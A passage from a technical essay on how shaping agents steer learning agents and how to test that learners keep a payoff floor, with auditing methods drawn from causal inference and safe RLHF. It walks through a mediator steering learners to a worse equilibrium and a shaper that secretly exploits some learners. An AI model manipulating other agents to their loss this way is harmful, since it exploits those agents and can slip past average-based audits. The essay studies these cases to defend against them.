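- They play two games alike if, once those actions are gone, the games differ only in labels and in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs.

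Shaping makes both assumptions harder to justify. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the assumption about dominated actions generally fails if the representatives play repeatedly or can make further commitments. For example, cooperation is dominated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round of the repeated game. The designer would have to treat the whole learning period as one large game, in which far fewer strategies are dominated.

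A learner may play equivalent games differently, depending on its learning rule. Exponential weights responds only to payoff differences, so adding 2 to every payoff does not change how the learner plays. Halving every payoff halves each update, so the learner takes about twice as long to make the same adjustment. The substitute game from the first section, which turns $v$ into $0.5v + 2.5$, would therefore change what this learner does unless the designer also doubled the learner's step size. A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it chose may react even to an added constant.

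A constant bonus is therefore the safest improvement to offer a learner, and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* gives a way to fund one. In a game of Chicken, two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. In every other outcome, their payoffs total 6. The players commit to the following scheme.

1. They choose "dare" or "swerve" as before, but only as labels on paper.
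2. Whatever the labels, they actually play an outcome with a total of 6.
3. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the labels would have given in the original game. If both wrote "dare", this leaves 24 points over, which go to an outside buyer.
4. Before play, they sell the buyer the right to that money and split the price.

A buyer who expects each player to write "dare" a sixth of the time would pay up to $24 \times (1/6)^2 = 2/3$. Each player then gains 1/3 whatever happens. Only the buyer needs a forecast, but the scheme requires that the buyer cannot influence play and that the players don't draw conclusions about each other from the price.

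If the players can pay only one another, a small gain for everyone is always possible when every outcome that might occur has a total payoff below the best available. If an outcome that might occur already has the best total, nobody can gain there without somebody else losing. Any improvement must then leave that outcome unchanged, and it may benefit only some of the players. In tests on random two-player games, allowing payments made these improvements much more common.

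The commitments also have to be binding. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest using contracts, or computer programs that can read one another. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out what their default versions would have done and replace that result only if it is inefficient. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who chooses which game two others will play, as a regulator or platform might.

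None of these results provides a payoff floor, because they improve only on what the players would otherwise have done. If the shaper would have held the learner to 0.10 per round, a bonus of 0.33 brings it to 0.43, still below a floor of 1. To provide a floor, the shaper would have to commit to playing as the baseline partner would, and take its profit from the better payoffs of the substitute game. The learner would then earn more than its uninfluenced payoff, and nobody would have to estimate that payoff, but the shaper would have to give up shaping.

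### When payments make up for the loss

If the shaper does push the learner's payoff down, it can pay the learner back. Let $L$ be the learner's payoff before any payment, $L_0$ its uninfluenced payoff and $\tau$ the payment. The floor requires

$$L + \tau \;\geq\; L_0 - \varepsilon .$$

Many steering algorithms require only that the payment $\tau$ is never negative. This secures the floor if the learner's underlying payoff stays the same or rises, but not if that payoff falls by more than the payment and the tolerance combined.

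*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how a mediator can steer learners to any pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises, at little cost. The mediator pays each player a small bonus for making its target move, plus a large compensation if it makes that move and another player doesn't. The target move is then always the best one, so no-regret learners converge on it. Once all players make their target moves, the mediator pays only the small bonus. By making the bonus smaller for longer interactions, it can bring the average payment as close to zero as it likes.

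The mediator's target can be a bad equilibrium. Suppose two learners in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 would have settled on stag and earned 4 each, but the mediator prefers hare. It offers each learner a bonus of 0.1 for hunting hare, plus another 4 if the other learner hunts stag.

| Learner's move | If the other hunts stag | If the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
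| Hare, with payments | 3 + 4 + 0.1 = 7.1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

Both learners move to hare and end up with 1.1 each per round, 2.9 points below their uninfluenced payoff, even though every payment was positive and the learners had no regret. The compensation protects a player from losses while others have not yet reached the target, but not from a low payoff at the target itself. As the payments vanish, the learner's long-run payoff approaches its payoff at the target equilibrium, so this kind of steering meets a long-run floor only if that payoff is at least $L_0 - \varepsilon$.

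Some targets require payments that never shrink. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good. A mediator wants both to invest every time. When investing loses money in bad conditions, payments that shrink to zero are not always enough, but a constant payment larger than the loss is. That payment also happens to meet a floor set at the value of not investing, which is always 0 in this game. It might not meet a higher floor, such as what the players would have earned by learning to invest selectively.

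In Widmer, Huang and He (2025), *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, the mediator steers a very large population whose rewards it has to learn, and tries to reach the desired behaviour while keeping the average payment to agents low. The comparison strategy offsets differences between the agents' own rewards for different actions, so that nobody wants to deviate. On a road network, the payments would be enough to keep a driver from switching routes given everyone else's choices, but they would not compensate for congestion caused by the target pattern itself. A floor would need a further payment to cover that congestion.

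A shaper can afford full compensation only under certain conditions. Let $P$ be its payoff before paying and $P_0$ its payoff under the baseline. With zero tolerance it has to pay $L_0 - L$, and it still gains from shaping only if $P - (L_0 - L) > P_0$, which is the same as

$$L + P \;>\; L_0 + P_0 .$$

Compensating the learner is worthwhile for the shaper only when shaping raises their combined payoff. The table applies this condition to the ShapeLLM results, assuming both sides measure payoffs in the same units.

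| Game and baseline | Total under the baseline | Total with shaping | Payment needed | Shaper under the baseline | Shaper after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection | 2.00 | 4.06 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 6.00 | 4.06 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 1.06 |
| Matching pennies, naive partner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The shaper could compensate the learner fully and still triple its own payoff against the mutual-defection baseline, but against tit-for-tat it would do better not to shape at all. In matching pennies, compensating the learner would mean giving back exactly what the shaper took.

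The way the shaper pays also matters, because the learner learns from any payment that enters its reward. A payment for cooperating would make cooperation look better than it is, and the learner would be worse off if the payments later stopped, as in the free-fall contract. Paying the same amount after every move doesn't change how the moves compare for a learner like exponential weights. If the learner is a program, the shaper can instead pay its owner and keep the money out of the training signal. A payment due only at the end also needs security, such as a deposit large enough to cover the greatest possible shortfall, because a shaper that has already taken its gain has little reason to pay.

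Payments can shift losses to someone else. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that letting learning agents pay one another often increases cooperation and total welfare. In second-price auctions, however, the bidders' agents can use payments to collude almost completely, and the auctioneer's revenue vanishes in the long run. A floor that covered only the bidders would not prevent this loss.

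## Testing who is protected when the floor holds on average

Most of the floors described so far limit an average. Suppose every learner would earn 1 point per round under the baseline, and a shaper's learners average 1.2. The floor holds, but that average could consist of 1.5 points in four runs out of five and nothing in the fifth. There are at least three possible reasons for the bad runs:

- Any learner might have had one, through bad luck early on.
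- They might always happen to the same kind of learner. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the learners that started out most cooperative ended up with the least.
- The shaper might draw a random number and exploit one learner in five, much as the mixture in the training example exploited 69% of learners.

### Three averages in one expectation

Let $\theta$ be the learner's type, meaning its starting policy and learning rule, and let $\omega$ be the random number the shaper draws at the start. $Y_1$ is the learner's total payoff with the shaper and $Y_0$ its total under the baseline. The ordinary floor requires $\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0] \geq -\varepsilon$, where the expectation averages over types, the shaper's draws and all remaining luck. Stronger floors take these out of the average one at a time:

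$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \theta] \geq -\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid \theta,\omega] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \theta] \geq -\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } \omega,$$

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_1 \geq \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \theta] - s \,\bigm|\, \theta,\omega\bigr) \geq 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } \omega.$$

The last line allows each run a tolerance of $s$ points and a small probability $\delta$ of falling short by more.

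| Source of variation | Stronger guarantee | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between learners | The floor holds on average for every type, or for the worst-affected 5% of types | Copies of each learner, or enough controls of every recognisable type |
| The shaper's own randomisation | The floor holds on average for every number the shaper might draw | The shaper's code, or a record of its draws |
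| Luck within one run | The run's total rarely falls more than $s$ below the uninfluenced payoff | Many reruns of the same learner, or a limit on how much one random event can matter |

Without copies of each learner, guaranteeing the floor for every type takes many more learners. In the earlier example, 769 shaped and 769 unshaped learners gave a margin of error of 0.1. Matching that precision for each of 20 types would take 15,380 learners in each group, and the guarantee would still cover only the differences between learners that the evaluator knew to look for.

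The same problem arises in research on language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes "safety compensation", where a model meets a limit on expected harmfulness because its very safe responses offset its unsafe ones. The paper instead uses a stricter constraint that applies to every prompt-response pair. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) likewise criticizes the use of a Lagrange multiplier because it enforces a constraint only on average. It substitutes a rectified penalty, which counts violations without letting slack elsewhere offset them.

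A designer could train a shaper in this way by adding up the learners' shortfalls and ignoring their surpluses. In the opening example, the ordinary constraint has 0.2 points of slack, so it doesn't affect the shaper's training. With surpluses ignored, the shortfall is one point in a fifth of runs, or 0.2 on average, which the shaper would be trained to reduce. But bad luck also produces shortfalls, even with the baseline partner, so the designer should average each learner's results over luck before setting surpluses to zero.

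### How much luck a single run needs to allow for

Luck matters less in a longer run only if the effects of each random event fade. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, makes this precise. Suppose that, for a given learner and shaper's draw, $T$ independent random events determine the learner's total payoff $Y$. If changing event $t$ alone can change the total by at most $c_t$, then

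$$\Pr\bigl(Y \leq \mathbb{E}[Y] - s\bigr) \;\leq\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives the tolerance

$$s \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)\,\textstyle\sum_t c_t^2}.$$

In a game with payoffs between 0 and 4, $c_t$ is 4 if each event affects only its own round. The tolerance is then $4\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)/2}$, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the tolerance per round shrinks as the game gets longer. If the effects of each event last for $m$ rounds, $c_t$ can be as high as $4m$, which makes the tolerance $m$ times larger. The table gives the tolerance in points per round for $\delta = 0.05$.

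| How long one random event affects payoffs | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 20 rounds | No guarantee | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| The whole run | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"No guarantee" means that the tolerance exceeds 4, the largest possible loss. The last row applies to a Stag Hunt learner whose early luck decides whether it settles on stag or hare. It also applies if we treat the shaper's initial draw as luck, because a decision to exploit the learner throughout affects every round. Playing more rounds does not average out the early luck or the initial draw.

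The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that every event has the largest possible effect. An evaluator who has copies of the learner can instead rerun it a few hundred times and see how low the worst 5% of totals fall.

### Counterfactual harm

An average can also rise because large gains for some learners outweigh losses for many others. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but Treatment 1 makes no one worse off. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so it leaves 10% of all patients worse off than no treatment would.

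They define the *counterfactual harm* of an action as the expected amount by which a person would have been better off under the default, counting only the cases where the person would have been better off. Benefit is the same quantity in the other direction. With the baseline as the default,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,Y_1-Y_0)\bigr]}_{\text{benefit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,Y_0-Y_1)\bigr]}_{\text{harm}} .$$

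Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 0.3. Treatment 1 does 0.3 of benefit and no harm, while treatment 2 does 0.4 of benefit and 0.1 of harm. The ordinary floor restricts only benefit minus harm, so a shaper may do any amount of harm if it does as much good elsewhere.

Richens and colleagues suggest giving harm extra weight in the agent's objective. They tried this on a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the average effect by 2%. The calculation assumes that each patient's random variation would have been the same at every dose.

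Penalising variation in payoffs would not have the same effect. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, and her AI assistant can multiply the investment, cancel it or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant penalised for variance never makes the trade, because the trade does not reduce the variance from the market. It would instead shrink or cancel the investment, which often costs Alice money. Similarly, a shaper penalised for the spread of learners' payoffs could reduce the penalty by holding back the learners that were doing well.

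### What a randomised trial cannot show

Suppose a trial randomly assigns learners to the shaper or the baseline partner, and 60% of shaped learners succeed at some task compared with 50% of unshaped ones. Shaping may have helped 10% of learners and hurt nobody, or it may have helped more than 10% and hurt some. We can't tell which from the trial, because each learner was in only one group.

Let $H$ be the fraction of learners that succeed without the shaper but fail with it. These learners are among the 50% that succeed unshaped and the 40% that fail when shaped, so $H$ is at most 40%, and it can be zero. The table shows two populations that would produce the same trial results.

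| Type of learner | Population with no harm | Population with the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 50% | 10% |
| Succeeds only without the shaper | 0% | 40% |
| Succeeds only with the shaper | 10% | 50% |
| Fails either way | 40% | 0% |

In general, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with the shaper,

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\leq\; H \;\leq\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

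Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the success rates alone cannot give tighter bounds, however large the trial. The effect on the worst-affected learners is just as uncertain. In this example, the worst-affected tenth might lose nothing, or shaping might turn all of them from successes into failures.

Information about the learners can narrow the range. Suppose there are two equally large groups. In group A, 90% succeed without the shaper and 70% with it. In group B, 10% succeed without it and 50% with it. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%, but the bounds on $H$ are now 20% to 30% in group A and 0% to 10% in group B. Shaping must therefore have hurt between 10% and 20% of all learners, even though the average rose.

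Kallus found a case where an average gain would leave some people worse off, using data on job counselling for unemployed people in France. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share in work after six months. The data were consistent with nobody losing out when the analysis ignored personal characteristics, but including them raised the lower bound on the share who would lose out above zero, even after allowing for sampling error.

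The same difficulty arises when payoffs can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than just success or failure. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers two worlds in which payoffs are spread evenly over that range in both arms of a trial. Treatment changes nobody's payoff in the first world, but in the second it turns a payoff of $y$ into $1-y$, so half the population loses. Both worlds produce identical trial data, including the averages and every percentile. Comparing the worst 5% of shaped learners with the worst 5% of unshaped ones therefore does not reveal who lost, since the two groups may consist of different learners.

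### What copies reveal, and what depends on the matching

Tests on copies of learners answer much of this question. Repeating the copying procedure many times from one learner's saved state estimates that learner's expected loss. Doing this for many learners shows what fraction of them the shaper leaves worse off in expectation.

Each estimate needs enough runs, because noise can make learners who gain seem to lose. If every learner really gains 0.1 points per round and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, about 16% of learners will seem to lose.

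It is harder to say whether the shaper harmed a learner in a particular run. Suppose one learner, copied many times, succeeds in 50% of runs without the shaper and 60% with it. Its success depends on a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the evaluator can match each run without the shaper to a run with it in several ways.

| Matching | Unshaped copy succeeds if | Shaped copy succeeds if | Pairs where only the unshaped copy succeeds |
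|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, same direction | $u < 0.5$ | $u < 0.6$ | 0% |
| Separate numbers | $u < 0.5$ | $u' < 0.6$ | 20% |
| Same number, opposite direction | $u < 0.5$ | $u > 0.4$ | 40% |

The success rates are the same in every row, but the fraction harmed ranges from 0% to 40%. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example with four outcomes. Listing the outcomes in a different order changes which one would have occurred under another action, and no data can show which order is right.

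They propose a rule called *counterfactual stability*, which lets the outcome change from one option to another only if the new action multiplies the second option's probability by a larger factor than the first's. The *Gumbel-max* method satisfies this rule. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest sum, using the same random numbers for the original action and the new one.

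This convention is reasonable but a poor test for harm. With one draw and two outcomes, it always produces the first row of the table, so it would show no harm whenever shaping raised the success rate.

An evaluator may adopt this convention without noticing. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, works this way. The researchers compared language models that shared their random numbers. Comparing average scores this way took up to 75% fewer samples and left the true difference unchanged. But sharing could change how often one model's answer beat another's, and even the models' ranking, however many samples there were. Similarly, matching doesn't affect the learner's true average loss but can change the measured fraction of runs in which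 the learner lost.

One could instead consider every possible way of matching. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the resulting bounds are often very wide, sometimes from 0 to 1, and that the uncertainty compounds over several steps. The paper narrows the bounds with two further assumptions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) keeps the Gumbel-max assumption and bounds the counterfactual probabilities when the model of the environment is itself uncertain.

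When testing a payoff floor, it helps to separate two kinds of randomness. Some random numbers represent events that would have happened anyway, such as the demand for a product on a given day, and these should be the same in both runs. Others only determine which move a learner tries, and there may be no fact about what the learner would have tried against another partner. The evaluator can average over this second kind and report each learner's expected loss, which does not depend on how random numbers are matched between runs.

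### Limiting harm when copying is impossible

A trial can sometimes put a limit on harm even when it cannot measure it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a method for choosing whom to treat, where outcomes are either good or bad, so that the probability of harming a new person stays below a limit $\alpha$.

1. Use part of the trial data to predict each person's outcome with and without treatment, and rank people by expected gain relative to the most harm the treatment could do.
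2. In the rest of the data, mark everyone whom treatment might harm. These are the treated people with bad outcomes and the untreated people with good ones.
3. For a new person, count the marked people who rank at least as well. Add one, then divide by the number of people in this part of the data plus one.
4. Treat the new person only if the result is at most $\alpha$.

With 1,000 people in the second part of the data and a limit of 2.5%, the method treats the new person if at most 24 marked people rank at least as well. Bad predictions make the method less useful but do not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee requires that the new person come from the same population as the trial and that nobody's treatment affect anyone else.

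Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Treating all 667 people in the test group would have harmed at most an estimated 3.9% of them. With a limit of 2.5%, the method selected 605 of them for treatment, and the estimated maximum harmed fell to about 2.5%. The share who ended with a low belief in their theory was 25.4%, compared with 27.4% if everyone had been treated and 10.0% if nobody had.

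A platform could use this method to decide which learners a shaper may deal with. It would have to define success with a threshold, such as earning at least 1 point per round, so a learner that fell from 3 points to 1.1 would not count as harmed. The limit also applies to harmed learners as a share of all learners, including those the shaper never deals with. If the platform let the shaper deal with only 5% of learners, a limit of 2.5% would allow the shaper to harm half of them. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) studies a similar harm limit with more than two treatments.

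Li, Wu and Shi (2026) make a stronger assumption in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* to estimate harm directly. They define the harm rate as the probability, given the person's current state, that an action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action or the action a reference policy would take. They subtract $\beta$ times this rate from each reward in the data and apply an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

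To calculate the harm rate, they have to assume how a person's two possible outcomes are related. If the outcomes follow normal distributions, with means $r_1$ and $r_0$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{harm rate} \;=\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_0 - r_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 36% if $\rho = 0$, 31% if $\rho = 0.5$ and 13% if $\rho = 0.9$. The data do not reveal $\rho$, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. They also assume that the data include everything that affected both the choice of action and its results.

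In simulations with 1,000 people and 20 time steps, the method had the lowest harm and the second-highest outcome of the policies compared. A second test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The ranges in the table cover assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Learned without regard to harm | 6.06 | 0.268 |
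| Harm penalty $\beta = 3$ | 5.32 to 5.70 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
| Harm penalty $\beta = 5$ | 5.09 to 5.25 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Harm penalty $\beta = 7$ | 4.90 to 5.10 | 0.065 to 0.077 |

The largest penalty cut the harm rate by more than 70% and the outcome by 16% to 19%. The sensitivity to the correlation $\rho$ is probably greater than the table suggests, because the policy learned without regard to harm has a reported harm rate of 0.268 at every value of $\rho$. The formula would normally give a different rate for each.

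The method also needs a change before it could enforce a payoff floor. It compares two actions in the person's current state, which earlier actions may already have made worse. Applied to a shaped learner, it would use the baseline in which the influence stops now, which has the weakness described earlier. To avoid that weakness, the evaluator would have to treat the choice between the shaper and the baseline partner as a single action and the learner's total payoff as its outcome.

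### High-confidence tests from language-model training

None of these methods tests whether a finished shaper is fit for release. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe a test for language models that could. They set aside some prompts, then train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a cautious estimate of its average harmfulness below a limit. After training, they use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average harmfulness. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

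The probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$, which the user chooses. With $\delta = 0.1$, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a small model, and none returned an unsafe one. This is reasonably good evidence that the bound holds, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce 30 safe results in a row only about 4% of the time. In a separate comparison, with one run at each of five limits, their method met all five, while an earlier method without the test missed the two strictest.

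The guarantee covers only average harmfulness, as scored by another trained model, so individual responses can still be harmful. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release. A shaper's guarantee would similarly assume that it will meet the same mix of learners, which could be false if learners that did badly stopped taking part.

To test whether individual learners are protected, the evaluator can count those whose expected loss exceeds the tolerance instead of measuring the average loss. If none of $n$ randomly chosen learners exceeds the tolerance, the 95% upper bound on the share of the population that does is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. With 300 learners, the bound is about 1%. If five of the 300 exceed the tolerance, it rises to about 3.5%. The evaluator needs copies of each learner to determine its expected loss.

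### An audit procedure

No published audit of a shaper appears to combine these tests, but together they suggest a workable procedure.

1. **Fix the terms in advance.** Before seeing any results, the auditor records the baseline, the learning period, the tolerance and the largest acceptable share of learners with a loss beyond it. Otherwise the shaper's owner could choose whichever baseline the shaper happened to pass.
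2. **Use fresh learners.** The auditor selects learners that played no part in training, in the proportions the shaper will meet, with extra learners of rare types. If the shaper fails and its owner retrains it, the next test needs new learners, because repeated attempts on the same ones would eventually succeed by chance.
3. **Run both conditions repeatedly.** Each learner's copies meet the shaper and the baseline partner several times. The auditor varies the shaper's random draws and records them, so that a lottery cannot pass for luck. If copying is impossible, the auditor runs a randomised trial and reports bounds on the fraction harmed.
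4. **Report the distribution of losses.** The report gives the average difference, the share of learners with a loss beyond the tolerance, the average loss among the worst-affected 5%, and separate results for each type of learner and each kind of draw. Each figure comes with a confidence bound.
5. **Keep measuring after shaping ends.** The shaped and unshaped copies go on to meet the same new partners, some cooperative and some exploitative, and continue to learn. The auditor adds these payoffs to the totals.

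The auditor has to measure what happens to learners, because the shaper's behaviour does not show whether it expects to harm them. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers cannot infer from an AI system's behaviour alone what harm it believes its decisions cause.

A shaped learner can finish ahead and then lose its lead because of habits it learned. The follow-up should therefore last until the two copies earn about the same per round, or for as long as the learner's owner plans to keep using it. If the gap never closes, the auditor should report a continuing loss per round, because a total would depend on when the measurement stopped.
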